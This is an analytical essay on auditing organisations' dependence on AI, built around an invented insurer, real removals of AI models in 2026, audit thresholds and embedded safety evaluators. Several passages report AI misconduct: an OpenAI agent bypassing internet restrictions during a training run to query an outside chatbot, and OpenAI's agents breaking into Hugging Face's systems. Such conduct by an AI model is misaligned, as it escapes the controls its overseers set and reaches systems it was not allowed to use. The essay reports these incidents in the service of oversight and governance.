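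"Reintegration" means bringing the contracted service back into the firm's own operations, for example by running a similar model on its own servers. It does not mean returning decisions to people, so an insurer with good engineers could truthfully answer "easy" even if it had no claims handlers left. The templates also have no field for who may stop the service or whether the firm could correct its past decisions, so they mainly address the third of the four questions.

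AI can also be hard to find in the register. None of the 19 service types is specific to AI, so the claims system would share a category with cloud software for booking holidays. If the supplier of an existing claims package added an AI feature in an update, the insurer might not have to change any of these entries. If the insurer's staff downloaded a free model and ran it on the company's own computers, there might be no supplier contract to record.

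The more detailed assessment applies only to services that support a "critical or important" function, and the firm decides which functions those are. Supervisors should therefore check how the firm classified its functions before being reassured by a short list of hard-to-replace suppliers.

Despite these gaps, an insurer could base its own measurement on the register. The European Commission allows firms to add further information in any format they choose. The insurer could add columns for the date of its last exit rehearsal, the recovery time it achieved, its fallback capacity and the names of the people allowed to stop the system. As with its decision register, it should keep the old versions.

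### When many firms share a supplier

A firm can assess its own alternatives accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if its supplier failed, because the supplier's other customers would be looking for a replacement too. Suppose 60 insurers buy their claims AI from supplier A, and all of them name supplier B as an alternative they could install in two months. If B can take on only five new customers a month, the last of the 60 will wait about a year.

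The Financial Stability Board (2025), an international body that monitors the financial system, identified direct and proxy indicators that authorities could use to track AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. Its case study of financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers covers criticality (how important a supplier's service is), concentration (how much of the market depends on it) and substitutability (how easily customers could switch to another supplier).

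Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. If 60 of 100 insurers are customers of A, 25 of B and 15 of C, the index is 60² + 25² + 15² = 4,450, out of a maximum of 10,000. But if A and B both build their products on the same underlying model, 85 insurers depend on one model developer. Assuming C uses a different developer's model, the index for model developers is 85² + 15² = 7,450, and B is a poor alternative to A if the shared model fails.

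DORA's register can show this overlap. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must list the subcontractors whose disruption would impair the service and rank each by its place in the supply chain. EU authorities use this information each year to designate critical technology suppliers. They could also use it to count how many firms ultimately depend on each model developer, provided suppliers disclose whose models they use.

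Such data is still scarce internationally. Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board found authorities were at an "early stage" of monitoring AI. Dependence on outside suppliers was among the vulnerabilities that authorities found particularly hard to track, because data was limited and suppliers' arrangements lacked transparency.

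### OpenAI's pauses of its own models

Several real removals in 2026 put parts of the four-part test into practice. In two of them, OpenAI restricted its own most capable models. In August, Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reported that the company had paused internal work with the then-unreleased Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls.

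The second pause was broader. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference (running a trained model) with tool use, broadly defined, for its most capable models.

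These pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had the authority and the technical means to stop the models. They are weaker evidence that the company could work without AI, because its staff could presumably still use less capable models. Stopping a system also cannot always undo what it has already done. In the September case, ending the training run could not recall the query the agent had sent.

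### When a supplier withdraws

An outside customer has much less control over a supplier's models than OpenAI had over its own. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the US government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government lifted the restrictions some weeks later (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*). A clause requiring three months' notice gives a customer little protection in such a case, because the supplier may have no choice about when to stop.

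Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, got much more warning in its dispute with OpenAI over access to OpenAI's models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI said it would end Cursor's access because it could not be sure that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, 76 days later. *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that this was the longest notice the contract allowed. The invented insurer could train about 12 handlers in that time.

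*OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (Tom's Guide, 2026) explains that the acquisition triggered a change-of-control clause, which lets one party act when the other gets a new owner. The decision had nothing to do with the quality of OpenAI's models. An insurer that checks only its own contract would miss such a clause in its supplier's contract with a model developer.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. He had an interest in making the loss look small, and even if the figure is right, it is a poor guide to the effect on individual customers. If one customer in twenty used only OpenAI's models and the rest never used them, the average would be about 5%, but those customers would lose every model they used.

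Customers also had to check which features would keep working. They could connect their own OpenAI account to Cursor and continue using its chat and agent functions, but Tom's Guide lists several functions that would not work this way, including autocomplete, background agents and the command-line tool. A company whose exit plan was to use its own account might not have discovered until 12 November that its overnight automations had stopped.

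The cut-off never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and added newer ones. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) adds that the deal included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs.

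The case therefore does not show how well customers would have coped. Those who ignored the notice lost nothing, and those who moved to other models may have wasted some effort. This was partly luck, because customers could not have known in September that the companies would reach a deal.

### The order to stop using Anthropic's models

The largest removal of an AI system in 2026 began on 27 February, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, though some had six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

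Some agencies found the change easy. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* quotes a Treasury spokesman as saying that roughly 100 engineers had moved from Claude to other coding tools without difficulty. A coding assistant is a favourable case for removal, because engineers can switch to another without rebuilding the software they are working on.

The State Department could drop Claude from StateChat within days because it had built the chatbot to run on more than one model. Thousands of its staff use StateChat for drafting, summarising and translation. NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026) relays a Reuters report of an internal memo saying that StateChat would use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now". The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called that model outdated. A count of the days that StateChat was unavailable would look excellent but miss any fall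 in the quality of its answers. Time to restore should therefore include the time it takes for the work to return to standard after the system is running again.

Two chatbots at NASA may have been harder to keep running, because it was unclear whether they could run on another model. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all its staff only in December, disabled it but kept users' histories, which would help anyone who later had to check work done with it.

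The Defense Department took the longest to stop using Claude. Claude ran inside Maven Smart System, the department's main platform for organising intelligence, which Palantir operates. Hegseth's six-month deadline passed in late August. By then, a government lawyer had given 30 September as the new target, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped.

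Accounts of the last few weeks conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, who said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) cites several people familiar with the matter who said Claude was still in use in the week before the October statement, including in military operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven.

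The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing whether Michael counted systems, users or hours of work. An organisation that wants to verify a removal should count requests to the old model in its network logs and invoices, and ask its suppliers for the same information about their products. According to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*, an Anthropic executive said in March that six agencies had ended contracts or stopped using its tools, and that ten more had contracts or used its tools through third parties. An agency that checked only its own contracts could miss the third-party use.

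Lauren Kahn of CSET, a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play". That is plausible for a model inside a platform like Maven, but the 220 days do not measure technical difficulty alone. The order came the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, which was a bad time to change intelligence software. In March a federal judge temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and the supply-chain designation, but the department continued to wind down its use of Claude.

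The judge later struck down the ban for federal agencies, on 27 August. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that an appeals court upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September, so the Defense Department could continue to exclude Claude. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that by then Anthropic was offering Claude to civilian agencies again and had extended its discounted deal to the end of October. An agency may therefore need to record how hard it would be to restore a system, as well as how hard it would be to remove it.

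Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because another developer could release a better one at any time. The State Department's experience supports him. But having several models protects an organisation against losing one supplier, and nearly all the reported transitions replaced one AI model with another. These transitions show how quickly agencies could change supplier, but they provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence analysts or programmers could do the same work without AI.

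### Rehearsals, quiet days and the cost of spare staff

The only good way to test an exit plan is to rehearse it. The insurer might plan for supplier B to take over within two months, but a trial with 500 old claims could show that B's system cannot read the insurer's scanned documents, or that the current supplier will not export the notes attached to each claim. The insurer should record the date of each rehearsal, how much of the work it covered, what failed and how long the repairs took.

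Rehearsals can also make removal look too easy, because managers prefer to hold drills on quiet days. If 300 claims arrive that day, the 16 handlers can decide 160 and leave 140 waiting. After a storm, 1,500 might arrive in a day, leaving 1,340 waiting. A supplier's systems may also be more likely to fail when all its customers are busy. The insurer could estimate the backlog after a storm without switching the AI off during a real one, by replaying the claims from a past storm in a simulation that uses the speeds measured in the drill.

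A short drill, like a short outage, can't show whether staff could manage without the system for long, because they can work late for two days but not for seven months.

The insurer can compare the cost of spare staff with the loss they would prevent. To cover all its claims after three months' notice, it would need to keep 35 handlers instead of 16. At £40,000 a year each, the extra 19 would cost £760,000 a year. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the supplier withdraws and no other system is available, and that the resulting backlog would cost £2 million. The expected loss is then £100,000 a year, far less than the cost of the extra staff. Keeping them would save money only if a withdrawal cost more than £15.2 million or were much more likely.

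Even an annual drill may be excessive for an AI that writes minutes of internal meetings, since people could take notes again the next day. For an insurer's claims system, the calculation omits harm to customers that the insurer doesn't pay for, such as weeks in a hotel or without a car. If an AI system runs a hospital's emergency department, the hospital could justify keeping spare staff at almost any realistic probability of failure.

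While the AI was working, the extra handlers could decide the randomly sampled claims that the insurer needs to check the AI's accuracy, and reopen old cases to look for errors. This work would offset part of the £760,000 and keep the handlers in practice.

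## Auditing the trend and deciding when to act

A seeded-error test or an exit rehearsal measures the AI's influence at the insurer on one date. To find out whether that influence is growing, the insurer has to repeat its measurements in the same way and compare the results. It also has to decide beforehand which results would make it act.

### Turning separate measures into an audit

An audit needs a baseline, ideally from before the insurer adopted the AI. If it is too late for that, the insurer can use today's figures and say so. The baseline should include the decision register, the number of handlers, their unaided speed, the catch rate, and the time needed to remove the system.

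Each report should give the change since the baseline as well as the change since the last report. The insurer's fallback capacity fell from 100% to 32% in a year. If it fell by 17 points each quarter, a rule that flagged quarterly falls of more than 20 points would never trigger, but one that flagged a fall of more than 20 points since the baseline would trigger after six months.

Definitions have to stay the same too. Suppose the insurer stops counting corrections under £10 as overrides, and 40 of December's 120 overrides were that small. The override rate drops from 3% to 2%, although handlers are working as before. When a definition has to change, the insurer should calculate the rate under both the old and new definitions for at least one period.

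Checking review logs takes little enough effort to do every month, while seeded-error and withdrawal tests might take place every six months and an exit rehearsal every year. Events such as a new model, a higher payment limit or the loss of a tenth of the handlers should prompt an extra check. Slow changes take several rounds to detect. With 200 inserted errors in each test, chance alone can move the catch rate by about eight points between tests. A decline of four points a year could therefore be due to chance after one year, but the total drop of 12 points after three years would be hard to dismiss.

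The audit should also report each type of decision separately. Suppose handlers catch 150 of 200 inserted errors, or 75%, the same as a year ago. They might have caught 135 of 150 wrong payments (90%) but only 15 of 50 wrong refusals (30%). Someone who saw only the overall figure would not know that handlers now miss most of the cases in which the AI wrongly refuses a customer.

The claims department chose the system and gets the credit for its savings, so someone who does not report to the head of claims should check the figures. That person should choose the sample and work from the payment log, the access settings and old versions of the register. For example, they could take 60 random payments that the department counts as "reviewed" and look for evidence that a handler opened each file. If all 60 pass, the share of wrongly labelled payments is probably below 5%.

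AI companies may have too many records for people to read. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. Auditors who rely on AI in this way should check part of its work by hand and state how much they checked, so that the audit does not become another decision that people approve without examining it.

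### How a composite score hides a collapse

Managers often want a single number. Suppose the insurer scores four things out of 100 and takes the average:

| Measure | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Decision types with a named owner | 40 | 90 |
| Handlers trained to review AI recommendations | 50 | 100 |
| Catch rate in seeded-error tests | 75 | 75 |
| Fallback capacity | 100 | 32 |
| Average | 66 | 74 |

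The score rises by eight points in a year when the insurer loses two-thirds of its ability to work without the AI. Better paperwork and more training offset this loss in the score, but they would not help the insurer decide 10,000 claims during an outage. A geometric mean, which gives low scores more influence, also rises, from 62 to 68.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem, because someone still has to choose how many training courses make up for one lost handler. The insurer should publish the separate scores and set a minimum for each. It can then use the average as an extra check.

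### Projecting a risk score forward

In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a protocol that combines minimum standards with a composite to help an organisation decide whether to automate a role and when to reconsider. They work at the AI research lab of the bank Santander, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy.

Automation must first promise a net benefit of at least 15%. The organisation then scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks:

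- Tacit knowledge: would the organisation lose judgement that comes from experience and that nobody can fully write down?
- Resilience: is there a manual fallback, how long an interruption is tolerable, and how many other automated systems depend on the role?
- Regulation: might the law require human oversight, and what would it cost to bring it back?
- Trust: would customers or staff object to losing a person?

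A score of 0.70 or more on any of these rules out full automation. If the high score is for tacit knowledge or resilience, people keep the role. If it is for regulation, AI does the work under human supervision. If it is for trust, AI assists a person who makes the decision.

The last check is the composite, a weighted average of the four scores with a stricter limit of 0.60, so it catches a role that scores 0.65 on everything. A low composite cannot offset a severe risk, because a role with one has already failed. In one of the paper's examples, incident triage (deciding how to respond when software breaks) scores only 0.08 for tacit knowledge but 0.82 for resilience, so people keep it. Even if its other two scores were 0.69, its weighted average would be about 0.54, and the composite alone would have allowed the organisation to automate it.

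To allow for change, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues project each score forward:

s(H) = clip(s(0) + drift × H, 0, 1)

Here s(0) is today's score, H is the number of years ahead, and drift is the expected change per year. The clip function keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score is calculated for one, three and five years ahead, and a review is mandatory on the first of these dates at which the decision would change.

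In the protocol's example, a role scores 0.62 for regulatory exposure, with a drift of 0.05 a year. The score would reach 0.67 after one year and 0.77 after three, so the organisation may automate the role now and must review it in three years. But the projected score reaches the 0.70 threshold after (0.70 − 0.62) ÷ 0.05 = 1.6 years. The review would come almost 17 months late because the method checks no date between one year and three. Calculating the crossing point directly would avoid this. The protocol also prescribes quarterly re-evaluation of automated roles, which could catch the crossing in time if it applies to these conditional approvals and staff score the role afresh each quarter.

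The drift rates have weak support. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues agreed them within their lab, drawing on earlier research, and give a brief reason for each:

| Risk | Drift per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | +0.03 | People lose knowledge as AI handles routine cases |
| Resilience | −0.02 | AI becomes more reliable, and a well-maintained manual fallback limits dependence |
| Regulation | +0.05 | More laws will require human oversight |
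| Trust | 0 | Reputation changes slowly |

They acknowledge that they have not calibrated these rates against several years of data. The review date depends heavily on these rates. In the example above, the crossing would come at four years with a drift of 0.02 and at one year with a drift of 0.08.

The negative drift for resilience is the hardest to accept, because it is right only if somebody maintains the manual fallback, and the same paper warns that fallbacks decay as automated tasks accumulate. A role that scores 0.74 today would fall to 0.68 in three years and become a candidate for automation only because time had passed. The opposite happened at the insurer, where fallback capacity fell by two-thirds in one year. An organisation that uses the formula should estimate the drift from its own repeated audits.

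Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also propose a warning for whole processes, because many small decisions to automate can add up. The warning appears when automated tasks reach 80% of a process's working time, unless regulation requires a person to be involved in at least one step. In a loan process with five equal steps, automating all five triggers the warning, and putting a legally required supervisor over the underwriting step cancels it. The calculation does not measure whether that supervisor catches errors, so a supervisor who approves everything would also cancel the warning.

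So far the protocol is a proposal with illustrative examples. The reference software does not yet make the projections, and a study comparing the protocol's results with past automation decisions has no results yet.

### The missing thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, but Bodkin and colleagues observed in October 2026 that neither company had proposed values at which these figures would trigger limits. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research in August, for example, but had not said whether it would do anything differently at 50% or 90%.

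Anthropic has since said that it has met a related threshold, for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told investors on 10 November that it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that the model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. The threshold is about speed, so it does not limit how much of the work Claude may lead.

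Even this threshold was hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Whether progress has doubled depends partly on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of a roughly twofold acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models.

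The best argument for fixed thresholds is that people can set them before they are under pressure. In September the insurer's claims manager raised the AI's payment limit to clear a backlog. Suppose the insurer had ruled in January that nobody could extend the AI's decision rights while fallback capacity was below 60%. If capacity was below that level in September, she would have had to find more staff or ask the board for an exception, and the exception would have left a dated record. Published thresholds also give outsiders something to check. METR could dispute Anthropic's view of the July models because the company had committed to a threshold.

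Critics object that a precise number can lose its connection to the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which one participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the risk. For example, the insurer could keep its fallback capacity at 61% but lose the only two people who understand flood claims. Chan and colleagues say that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, and that their metrics are most useful together. They would be particularly concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while people found more defects in its work.

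These objections are persuasive against a threshold that automatically shuts a system down, but much weaker against one that triggers a review, because a false alarm then leads only to a few meetings. The insurer could use two thresholds. Below 60% fallback capacity, it would hold a review and give the AI no new decision rights. Below 40%, it would have to hire handlers or return some claims to people. If a withdrawal test put capacity between 50% and 70%, the insurer should assume it was below 60%.

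The insurer also needs a rule for missing results, or a department could avoid a bad figure by postponing the test. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits in which work pauses if the audit meeting is not held on time. The insurer could similarly freeze the AI's decision rights whenever a test is overdue.

### Who could carry out the audit

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic has given METR the broadest access so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings,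 and METR can publicly question the redactions. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

Some evaluators are more independent than others. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consultancy, for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

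OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
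- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

These are safety assessments. The monitoring work is relevant to whether human and automated oversight works, but none of the announced topics covers which decisions OpenAI's models may make, how much its staff depend on them, or whether the company could remove them.

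The terms would also make such questions hard to investigate, because auditors often need interviews to learn whose judgement settles a decision. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees whom the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a further condition, under which Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish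 it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to attest.

RAND's planned "agency audits" would address decision authority directly. In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux said that governments, companies and researchers could use them to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Audits tied to new models would have missed everything that happened at the insurer, which introduced no new models that year, so a change in decision rights should also trigger an audit. Boudreaux did not say whether the audits would also measure lost skills or the cost of removal.

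For most organisations, internal auditors are the realistic choice. They already have access to the records and can examine decision rights, dependence and removability if the board asks. Their weakness is that they work for the company they audit. Bodkin and colleagues suggest rotating auditors and excluding anyone who worked on or supervised the project. Certification is a poor substitute for an internal audit. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its audits check whether management processes exist. An insurer could have a documented staffing process and still be unable to decide most of its claims without AI.

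Lawmakers have also turned to audits, in Illinois' SB 315 and California's 2026 law on AI auditors. How much a legally required audit reveals about accumulated influence depends on what the auditor has to check. If it is a compliance audit, which confirms that a developer follows its own safety framework, it would cover decision rights, dependence or removability only where the framework contains commitments about them.

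### How people game the measures

Once managers reward a number, staff have a reason to improve the number rather than the work. If the insurer demanded an override rate of 5%, handlers would need 200 overrides a month instead of 120. They could make up the other 80 by changing payments by £1 on the last day of the month. An auditor can look for clusters of small changes near the deadline.

Relabelling a decision can have a larger effect. In December the AI settled 5,000 claims without review. Suppose a supervisor now approves them in daily batches of 250, at five minutes a batch. The insurer can report that a person approves every claim, although each one gets 1.2 seconds of attention. The auditor could notice that reviewed claims had risen from 4,000 to 9,000 while the time spent on review had risen by less than two hours a month. Counting a claim as reviewed only when somebody has opened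 the file prevents this.

Counting clicks, opened documents or ticked boxes measures activity on a screen. Staff can open each file and close it again, and a simple script could produce the same record. Testing whether reviewers catch seeded errors is harder to game, because they have to notice what is wrong.

People can also stay below a limit by splitting a decision. A repair bill of £1,800 becomes two payments of £900, each small enough for the AI to approve alone. To find these cases, the auditor should add up all the payments for each incident.

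The inputs to a formal protocol are open to the same pressure. In *When Not to Automate*, an analyst rates how much expert judgement a role needs from 1 to 5. Lowering that rating from 5 to 4 reduces the tacit knowledge score by about 0.04, enough to turn a failing 0.72 into a passing 0.68. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues require a dated signature for every change to a threshold or weight, so nobody can quietly adjust the rules to get the desired result. But they acknowledge they have not measured whether two analysts would give a role the same ratings. An organisation could have two people rate each role separately and investigate any disagreement that changes the outcome.

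### Cost and staff surveillance

Some managers will object that all this measurement would use up the time the AI saves. The insurer can estimate the cost in hours:

| Activity | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| Deciding 200 random claims from scratch, twice | 200 |
| Preparing and reviewing 200 seeded errors, twice | 240 |
| Auditor's checks of the raw records, four times | 160 |
| Withdrawal test with four handlers for two weeks, twice | 640 |
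| Total | 1,240 |

In December staff spent 1,700 fewer hours on claims than in January, or 20,400 fewer hours a year at that rate. The audit would use about 6% of that time. The net share would be lower, because the four handlers would still be deciding claims during the withdrawal test.

The objection is much stronger for a small company, because the number of cases an auditor needs depends little on the size of the business. An insurer with 500 claims a month would save 1,020 hours a year, and the first three activities would take 600 of them. It might be better off with a decision register, a yearly drill and a set of seeded errors shared with other customers of the same supplier.

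Employees may object that the audit is surveillance. Review times, override rates and time-tracking software can show a manager how fast each person works, and an employer could easily use an audit of the AI as an excuse to discipline slow handlers. That would be unfair to staff, and it would give handlers who feared for their jobs more reason to game the audit.

Much of the audit needs no information about individuals, because decision rights, stopping times and fallback capacity describe the organisation, and the AI's logs describe the AI. Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. When the insurer needs data on human review, it can report results for groups of at least five handlers, delete names after the auditor has checked the records, and forbid managers from using the results in performance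 reviews.

With only 16 handlers, these protections limit what the insurer can publish. If two people review all the flood claims, publishing a catch rate for flood claims would expose them. The insurer could combine flood claims with another type in the published report and let only the auditor see the separate figures.
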